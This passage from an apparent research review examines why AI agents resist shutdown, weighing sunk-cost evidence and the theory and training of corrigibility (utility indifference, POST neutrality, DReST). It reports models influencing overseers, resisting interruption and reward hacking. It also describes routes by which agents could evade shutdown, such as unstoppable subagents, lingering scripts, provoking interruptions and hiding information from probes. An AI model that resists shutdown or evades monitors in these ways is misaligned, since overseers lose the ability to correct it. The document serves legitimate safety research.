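Sunk cost also predicts no effect of volatility, because past effort only accumulates. A rise in resistance towards the end of a task, such as DeepSeek's in ShutdownMod, fits both sunk cost and a simple value estimate. More resistance late in a failing task would count against a simple value estimate, but desperation as well as sunk cost could produce it.

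Past work can also matter for forward-looking reasons, because it leaves less to do and an interruption may destroy it. When Gemini reasoned that it must not lose its progress in the mathematics task, it was referring to answers that could still earn credit if submitted, so that progress was part of the value gap and not a sunk cost.

### Do bad results make models persist?

People sometimes put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini to see whether a language model does the same. They adapted a classic experiment in which a financial executive puts $10 million into one of two company divisions, learns how it performed, and then divides another $20 million between them. People who made the first choice themselves tend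 to invest more in that division after bad results.

o4-mini did the opposite. When it had made the first choice itself, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million after bad results and $14.41 million after good ones. When a predecessor had made the choice, the averages were $5.18 million and $14.19 million. Responsibility for a bad result made the model slightly less willing to persist, as one would expect if it follows its estimate of future returns.

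In a second study, the model advised an executive on a new investment. In 500 trials, it never supported a plan to reinvest in the same division after bad results. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also seems to have backed only 12.6% of the plans to switch divisions. It may have rejected most proposals after bad news, whatever they were.

The other two studies found much more escalation. When two models discussed the investment after bad results, they escalated in 46.2% of trials if one of them had the final say, and in 99.2% if they decided as equals. These figures need caution because the paper reports inconsistent averages. The average share of money for one division is given as 0.462 and 0.992 in the two conditions but 0.487 overall. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73.

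In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the executive was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college tuition, and their stock options and reputation depended on the division. They therefore had selfish reasons to care about the division's future. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't separate the effects of past commitment, present incentives, and the model playing the part it was given.

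In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested sunk cost more directly. Bose told gpt-oss-120b that a project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. Some prompts also mentioned the money already spent. Mentioning it changed how often the model chose to continue by less than 2 points in each of twelve conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the prompts gave the project's prospects, which an agent at work has to judge for itself.

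Agents that had to make this judgement often persisted. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave search agents a fabricated record of ten steps along a dead-end line of inquiry and, for comparison, an equally long record of neutral searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line after the dead-end record. The switching rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, and from 87% to 23.5% for Qwen3-Next.

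Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. This counts against sunk cost in the usual sense, since people escalate most when they feel responsible for the losing choice. The record of that work may instead have suggested what to search for next, or made the dead end look promising. In the second case, the agent would persist because its value estimate was too high. Xiao and Yu did not measure that estimate, so their results leave both possibilities open.

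None of these experiments included a stop request, so they don't test whether a model obeys one. Still, the cleanest results, from Barkett and Bose, give little reason to expect past investment alone to make a model resist interruption.

### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) provides three criteria for judging such studies: whether a test measures the property it claims to measure (construct validity), whether it covers the whole property (content validity), and whether its results would hold in realistic settings (external validity). A study that scores "insufficient" on any criterion counts only as speculative evidence. The scores are rough, because the three raters, working independently, all agreed on 60% of them.

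Uuk and colleagues rated self-preservation in AI systems "weakly plausible" from two studies, and found that a stricter rater would call it speculative. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their search ended in August 2025, and they scored none of the experiments in this section.

Under the same criteria, the escalation study would probably count as speculative, because it used one model and invented business cases. Bose's sunk-cost result has the same weakness. Google DeepMind's study has better construct validity because the team changed the instructions to test a rival explanation, but it used a single environment that Gemini often treated as a puzzle. SURVAIVAL is the strongest of the group. It covers nine types of decision and 15 models, and its matched pairs test whether apparent self-preservation actually protects the agent. Its main weakness is realism,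 because one older model, GPT-4.1-mini, simulated every person and every tool result.

The evidence that agents respond to what they or others would lose by stopping is therefore better than it was when Uuk and colleagues ended their search. But none of these studies measured a value estimate, so as evidence about value estimates they would all fail on construct validity. Google DeepMind's study comes closest, with one version in which the agent would lose the whole task by stopping and another in which it would lose nothing. None of the experiments tested an agent between those extremes, such as a coding agent whose chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.3.

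## Ways to weaken the link between value estimates and resistance

An agent whose chance of success moves between 0.9 and 0.3 loses more by stopping at some moments than at others. A remedy can reduce that loss, called the value gap, remove needless movement from the value estimate, or keep the gap from affecting behaviour. Among the measures from earlier experiments, off-policy learning can leave an agent with almost no gap, and instructions that clearly gave stop requests precedence produced full compliance even when stopping meant losing the whole task. Verifying stop requests removes a different reason for continuing, doubt about the sender.

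A penalty for resisting leaves the gap in place, so it works only when it is larger than the gap. A penalty of 0.5 deters an expected-reward maximiser whose gap is 0.3, but not one whose gap is 0.9. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) also object in *Corrigibility* that penalties for deceiving or manipulating programmers give an agent a reason to search for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist.

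### Paying the agent for what it loses

Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adds a payment, f, to the agent's reward if someone stops it. The payment is only a number in the agent's calculations:

f = V(continue) − V(stopped)

Adding f to the value of being stopped makes the new gap, V(continue) − [V(stopped) + f], equal to zero. If the coding agent's chance of success is 0.9 and being stopped is otherwise worth nothing, it receives 0.9 for stopping. If being stopped is worth more than continuing, f is negative and removes any reason to seek a stop.

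Soares and colleagues prove that this works in a model with three stages. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent expects the same total reward whether or not they press the button, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press and won't accept even a tiny loss on its task to do so. After a press, nothing the agent does can change the added reward, so it follows its shutdown goal.

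The proof requires a payment that matches the agent's current prospects. Suppose the developers instead fix the payment at 0.6, the agent's average chance of success.

| Value estimate | Gap with no payment | Gap with a fixed payment of 0.6 | Gap with a payment that follows the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent has a reason to resist interruption when its value estimate is 0.9, but when the estimate is 0.3 it has a reason to get itself interrupted, perhaps by breaking something its supervisor will notice. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that is initially indifferent to interruption and then wins the lottery.

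If the estimate spends half its time at 0.9 and half at 0.3, the average gap is zero, but the swings still raise resistance. In the graded formula, with a penalty of 0.2 and τ at 0.1, the agent resists 73% of requests when the estimate is high and 0.7% when it is low, or 37% overall. With a compensating reward that follows the estimate, it would resist 12%.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows that a compensating reward chosen in advance has to be exact. In a simulated car factory, an agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars earn 1 by default, both before and after the press. The agent can give up a tenth of its petrol output to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly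 2 ends the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies to bring the press forward. If people choose the reward when they press the button, the agent can lobby over the amount instead. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent calculate the compensating reward itself when the button is pressed.

### Where the payment gets its estimate

If the agent's own current estimate sets the reward for stopping, errors in that estimate don't create a gap between what the agent expects from continuing and what it receives for stopping. For example, if success is worth 1, an agent that wrongly puts its chance of success at 0.9 receives 0.9 for stopping, even if its true chance is 0.5. If a separate critic sets the reward, the gap is the difference between the critic's estimate and the agent's. When each estimate has an independent error with a standard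 deviation of 0.1, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

Suppose the compensation for interruption is always one step out of date, and the task gives no reward along the way. The gap between the agent's current estimate and its compensation is then the current estimate minus the previous one, which is the latest TD error. When the coding agent's estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, the gap is 0.6 for one step. The agent's only reason to resist would be that latest jump, regardless of the level of the estimate.

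The critic's accuracy also matters if developers compensate the agent for interruptions during training. They could end each interrupted episode with a reward equal to the critic's estimate, which makes the TD error zero, so the agent learns nothing from the interruption. But uninterrupted episodes give the agent the reward it earns from the task. If the critic estimates a 0.7 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5, interrupted episodes earn 0.7 while the others average 0.5, and the agent learns to get itself interrupted.

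GRPO has no critic, but developers could give an interrupted attempt the average reward of the other attempts in its group. If that average is 0.5, an attempt whose expected reward had reached 0.9 would receive 0.4 less than expected, so the model could still learn to avoid interruption when a task is going well.

These are predictions from the theory. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals specify what an agent should value but not how to train it to have those values.

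### What indifference leaves out

Until someone presses the shutdown button, an indifferent agent acts as if nobody ever will, so it won't sacrifice anything to remain stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't make the machines obey the shutdown button if doing so takes any extra effort, however bad the consequences would be in a shutdown. Similarly, a coding agent might start a script that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

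Another failure depends on swings in the agent's value estimates. Suppose an agent will receive a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The reward for being stopped equals what the agent expects when the button isn't pressed, which with the arm in place happens only on heads. The agent therefore gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent gains from this trick only when its prospects vary. It then benefits from arranging to be stopped after bad news and from removing anything that would stop it after good news.

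Holtman builds a safety layer in which the agent computes the payment, and proves that it meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including that any new agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. The proof assumes that nothing in the agent's world is strong enough to break the safety layer. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so the simulations don't show what happens when value estimates are wrong. In later work, Holtman found a case in which an agent meets every formal requirement but is still harder to correct than one would like.

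In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out when utility indifference keeps a person in control. The person must still be able to recognise when to stop the agent, and the agent must still be able to shut down, no matter what it did earlier. Every instruction must have some chance of occurring, and stopping must never leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline. The building-site agent fails the requirement that it can still shut down.

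Carey and Everitt also analyse a refinement called causal indifference. The agent picks the plan with the best total value across two cases, one in which someone tells it to stop and one in which nobody does. It ignores any influence its actions have on which case occurs, so it prepares for a stop request without trying to prevent or provoke one. The method has no compensating reward that must match the value estimate, so a jump in the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 gives the agent no new reason to prevent a request.

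A high estimate could still lead the agent to evade shutdown. The agent loses an amount k if it fails to shut down in the world where someone tells it to. Suppose k is 0.6, and handing the job to a subagent that can't be stopped would raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 1. The agent hands the job over, because it gains 0.7 in the world where no one tells it to shut down and loses only 0.6 in the world where someone does. The guarantee Carey and Everitt prove therefore requires a large enough k. Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep its supervisor properly informed.

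### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Utility indifference makes stopping and continuing equally good, whereas Thornley proposes training an agent that doesn't rank them at all. Under this condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

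Lacking a preference between two runs is different from rating them equally. An agent that rated a 5-step run and a 50-step run equally would prefer the longer one after any improvement to it, but an agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference, however large the improvement. The theorem that agents are seldom indifferent between short and long runs does not apply to POST because it assumes that the agent can rank every pair.

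An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would still be dangerous. Thornley replies that having no preference between short and long runs wouldn't lead to this, because real choices are never between fixed run lengths. Whatever a competent agent does, it should expect some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. If it has no preference between them, it has no reason to give anything up to make either more likely, just as someone with no favourite ice cream wouldn't pay to choose the flavour. It therefore compares its options separately for each run length and rejects any option that is worse for some length and better for none, which Thornley calls neutrality.

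Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make 2. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change how many paperclips the agent expects to make later.

| Later paperclips | Average if it allows | Average if it resists | Short run: allow or resist | Long run: allow or resist |
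|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1 or 0 | 1.5 or 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 or 0 | 3 or 2 |
| 200 | 21 | 180 | 1 or 0 | 201 or 200 |

An expected-reward maximiser compares the averages, so it allows shutdown when its prospects are poor and resists when they are good. A neutral agent always allows shutdown, because doing so yields 1 more paperclip at either run length. The later paperclips appear on both sides of the long-run comparison and cancel. Swings in the value estimate should therefore not affect the neutral agent's choice, provided they change the value of a long run equally whether or not it resists.

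That condition can fail. An agent that resists and survives might take its survival as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 later paperclips instead of 2. Resisting then yields more in the long run than not resisting, 10 paperclips against 3, and neutrality alone doesn't determine which the agent chooses. Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so an agent that reasoned this way would put very little effort into resisting.

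Neutrality also leaves open whether to make an investment that loses if the run is short and gains if it is long. For these cases, Thornley uses further conditions to derive a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up the value of each option across run lengths and ignores how likely the option makes each length. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any moment, but who might still save for next year.

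### Training agents to be neutral

The training method is a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times, with no memory of earlier runs. The grid contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

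Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run twice. If it chooses the long run again, the exponent is 2 − 1 = 1, and collecting everything available earns 0.9. If it chooses the short run, the exponent is 0 − 1 = −1, and collecting everything available earns 1.11. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could earn more by planning which length to choose each time. An agent without memory has to use the same odds in every run, and it earns the most on average with even odds. Over 32 runs, it would average 32.7 in total with even odds, compared with 15.9 if it always took the long run. Dividing by m also keeps a long run with 100 coins from earning more than a short run with one.

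Thornley reports that the method worked in simple reinforcement learning agents in 2025. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then applied it to neural networks and tested them on gridworlds and prompts outside the training set. Their usefulness score is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length of its run. Their neutrality score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

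| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | about 0.96 |

An agent that split its choices 79% to 21% would score about 0.75 for neutrality. On the training gridworlds, the agents with the ordinary reward were more useful than the DReST agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training set.

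The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered multiple-choice questions about what to do in a gridworld. In 1,000 test questions, the version trained with an ordinary reward chose the long run every time, and the DReST version chose it 436 times. The test coins were worth 30 to 55, up from at most 25 in training, so higher values did not restore the preference for long runs. This is some evidence that neutrality persists when expected reward is higher, but the model made only one choice per question, so its expected reward never changed during a task.

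Cullen and colleagues also gave the models 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer would increase the models' expected reward. The ordinary version influenced the overseer in 91% of them, and the DReST version did so in 47%. That is a large drop, but a neutral agent should almost never have done so, because keeping the oversight gave a higher reward for a given run length. A rate near one half suggests that the DReST model had learned to choose at random, but had not learned to avoid giving up reward for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues plan to test neutrality under uncertainty.

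DReST might even make value estimates less stable during training. The reward for a run depends on earlier runs that the agent can't observe, so situations that look the same lead to different rewards. Cullen and colleagues warn that the critic's estimates could oscillate as a result, but PPO and A2C both rely on critics and both learned successfully.

### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality can reduce performance by an unlimited amount. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and pressing the delay button leads to a long run with 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A neutral agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5, and its loss grows with the number of coins in the long run. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares it only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad argues that better evidence about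 when agents resist shutdown would help show whether neutrality is worth this loss.

The stronger rule that Thornley derives reduces this drawback by allowing long-term investments, but doesn't remove it. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down afterwards. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely and honest work makes it 1% likely, so honest work is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more than honest work whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can still stop the agent and retrain it to avoid theft.

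A different weakness matters more for volatility, because neutral agents can respond to swings in value before they happen. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent is about to observe a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, the agent's run will be long and worth $2. If it goes well, the agent will probably be shut down early with $2, but would make $5 in a long run. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that makes shutdown less likely if the toss goes well. This raises the average value of a long run from $2.50 to $3.33, because more long runs now follow a good toss. A short run is still worth $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot.

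Once the toss has gone well, the same agent would not spend resources to resist shutdown. Thornley therefore expects this problem only when an agent can bind itself in advance, and argues that the resources this takes discourage it. But a coding agent may be able to bind itself using few resources, by starting a script. Neutrality therefore protects better against a swing in the agent's value estimates that has already happened than against one the agent can foresee.

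POST is meant as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it is of little use if training instils it no more reliably than the right goals. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this concern but hope that POST will be easier to instil, because it is a simple condition and run length is easy to observe.

### Steadier estimates

Developers can also reduce errors in the value estimate itself by using an ensemble, which averages several estimates to reduce the noise they don't share. Suppose noise pushes an agent over its threshold for disabling its off-switch at 5% of moments. Over 20 independent moments, the agent has a 64% chance of crossing the threshold at least once. Averaging four estimates with independent, bell-shaped errors halves the noise and cuts that chance to 1%. However, estimates trained on the same data tend to share errors. If half the variance of the error is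 common to all of them, the chance stays at 18% or higher no matter how many are averaged.

Overestimation widens the gap in estimated value between continuing and being interrupted, even when the estimate is steady. Double estimators correct this overestimation, and better-calibrated critics would reduce both overestimation and volatility. The Atari experiments on double estimators did not include an off-switch, so any effect on resistance is an untested prediction.

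Steadying the value estimates can't remove justified swings. When the coding agent's tests begin to pass, its chance of success may really rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and a perfect critic's estimate would rise just as much. Steadying can also increase resistance in an agent that normally resists, because swings lower its resistance. A language model agent that runs without a critic has no separate component to correct.

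### Making interruption cheaper

A supervisor can also shrink the gap by making sure that stopping doesn't destroy the work. Suppose a stopped task later resumes from a saved state with probability q, with nothing lost. Being stopped is then worth q × V(continue), which leaves a gap of

(1 − q) × V(continue)

If q is 0.9, a drop in the estimate from 0.9 to 0.3 shrinks the gap only from 0.09 to 0.03. The value of resuming rises and falls with the agent's prospects, so nobody has to calculate compensation. With a penalty of 0.2 and τ at 0.1, the chance of resistance falls from 99.9% to 25% at the high estimate and from 73% to 15% at the low one.

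Saving the agent's state automatically, submitting finished work when a stop request arrives, and passing the task to a successor would all weaken the link between value estimates and resistance. The evidence for this is indirect. All three models in Google DeepMind's experiment complied in every run once they had submitted their answers. In SURVAIVAL, agents blocked the right outcome less often when others could cover their work, but the effect of a better successor was not statistically significant. None of these experiments compared an agent whose own work would resume with one whose work would be lost.

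The agent also has to believe that its work will resume. An honest supervisor can't promise this when stopping a task because it is harmful. Generous terms for resuming could also give the agent a reason to provoke an interruption. For example, an agent with few tokens left might value being stopped more than continuing if it would resume with a fresh budget.

### Internal signals as safeguards

If a probe could detect when an agent's prospects had changed sharply, a supervisor could then save the work, withdraw risky permissions or review the agent's actions more closely. This would focus these precautions on the moments when resistance seems most likely, though it wouldn't change the gap.

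Such warnings would often be wrong. Suppose 1% of moments lead to resistance, and a probe flags 80% of those moments along with 10% of the others. Only about one warning in 13 would be correct. That may be acceptable if a warning only triggers saving a file, but not if it ends the run. Early in a run, probes on coding agents also did little better than chance when comparing attempts at the same task, so they might miss early changes.

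Steering could act on behaviour more directly. Adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and reward hacking in Anthropic's experiments, so it could plausibly also stop a failing task from leading to resistance. Using it against non-compliance is still a proposal.

If developers trained a model until the warning signal disappeared, the model could lower a probe's reading either by changing its behaviour or by representing the same information in a way the probe can't read. The training would reward both equally. Anthropic's steering experiments showed that calm reasoning doesn't guarantee the underlying state has gone. Training against value signals could also damage the model's abilities, since zeroing the coordinates that best predicted success made one model much worse at mathematics. Developers could keep some probes out of training as an independent check, but if the model had learned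 to hide the information thoroughly, those probes might also fail to detect it.

A supervisor does not need the agent's cooperation if they can end its process or cut off its access from outside, as Yue did when she killed OpenClaw's processes.
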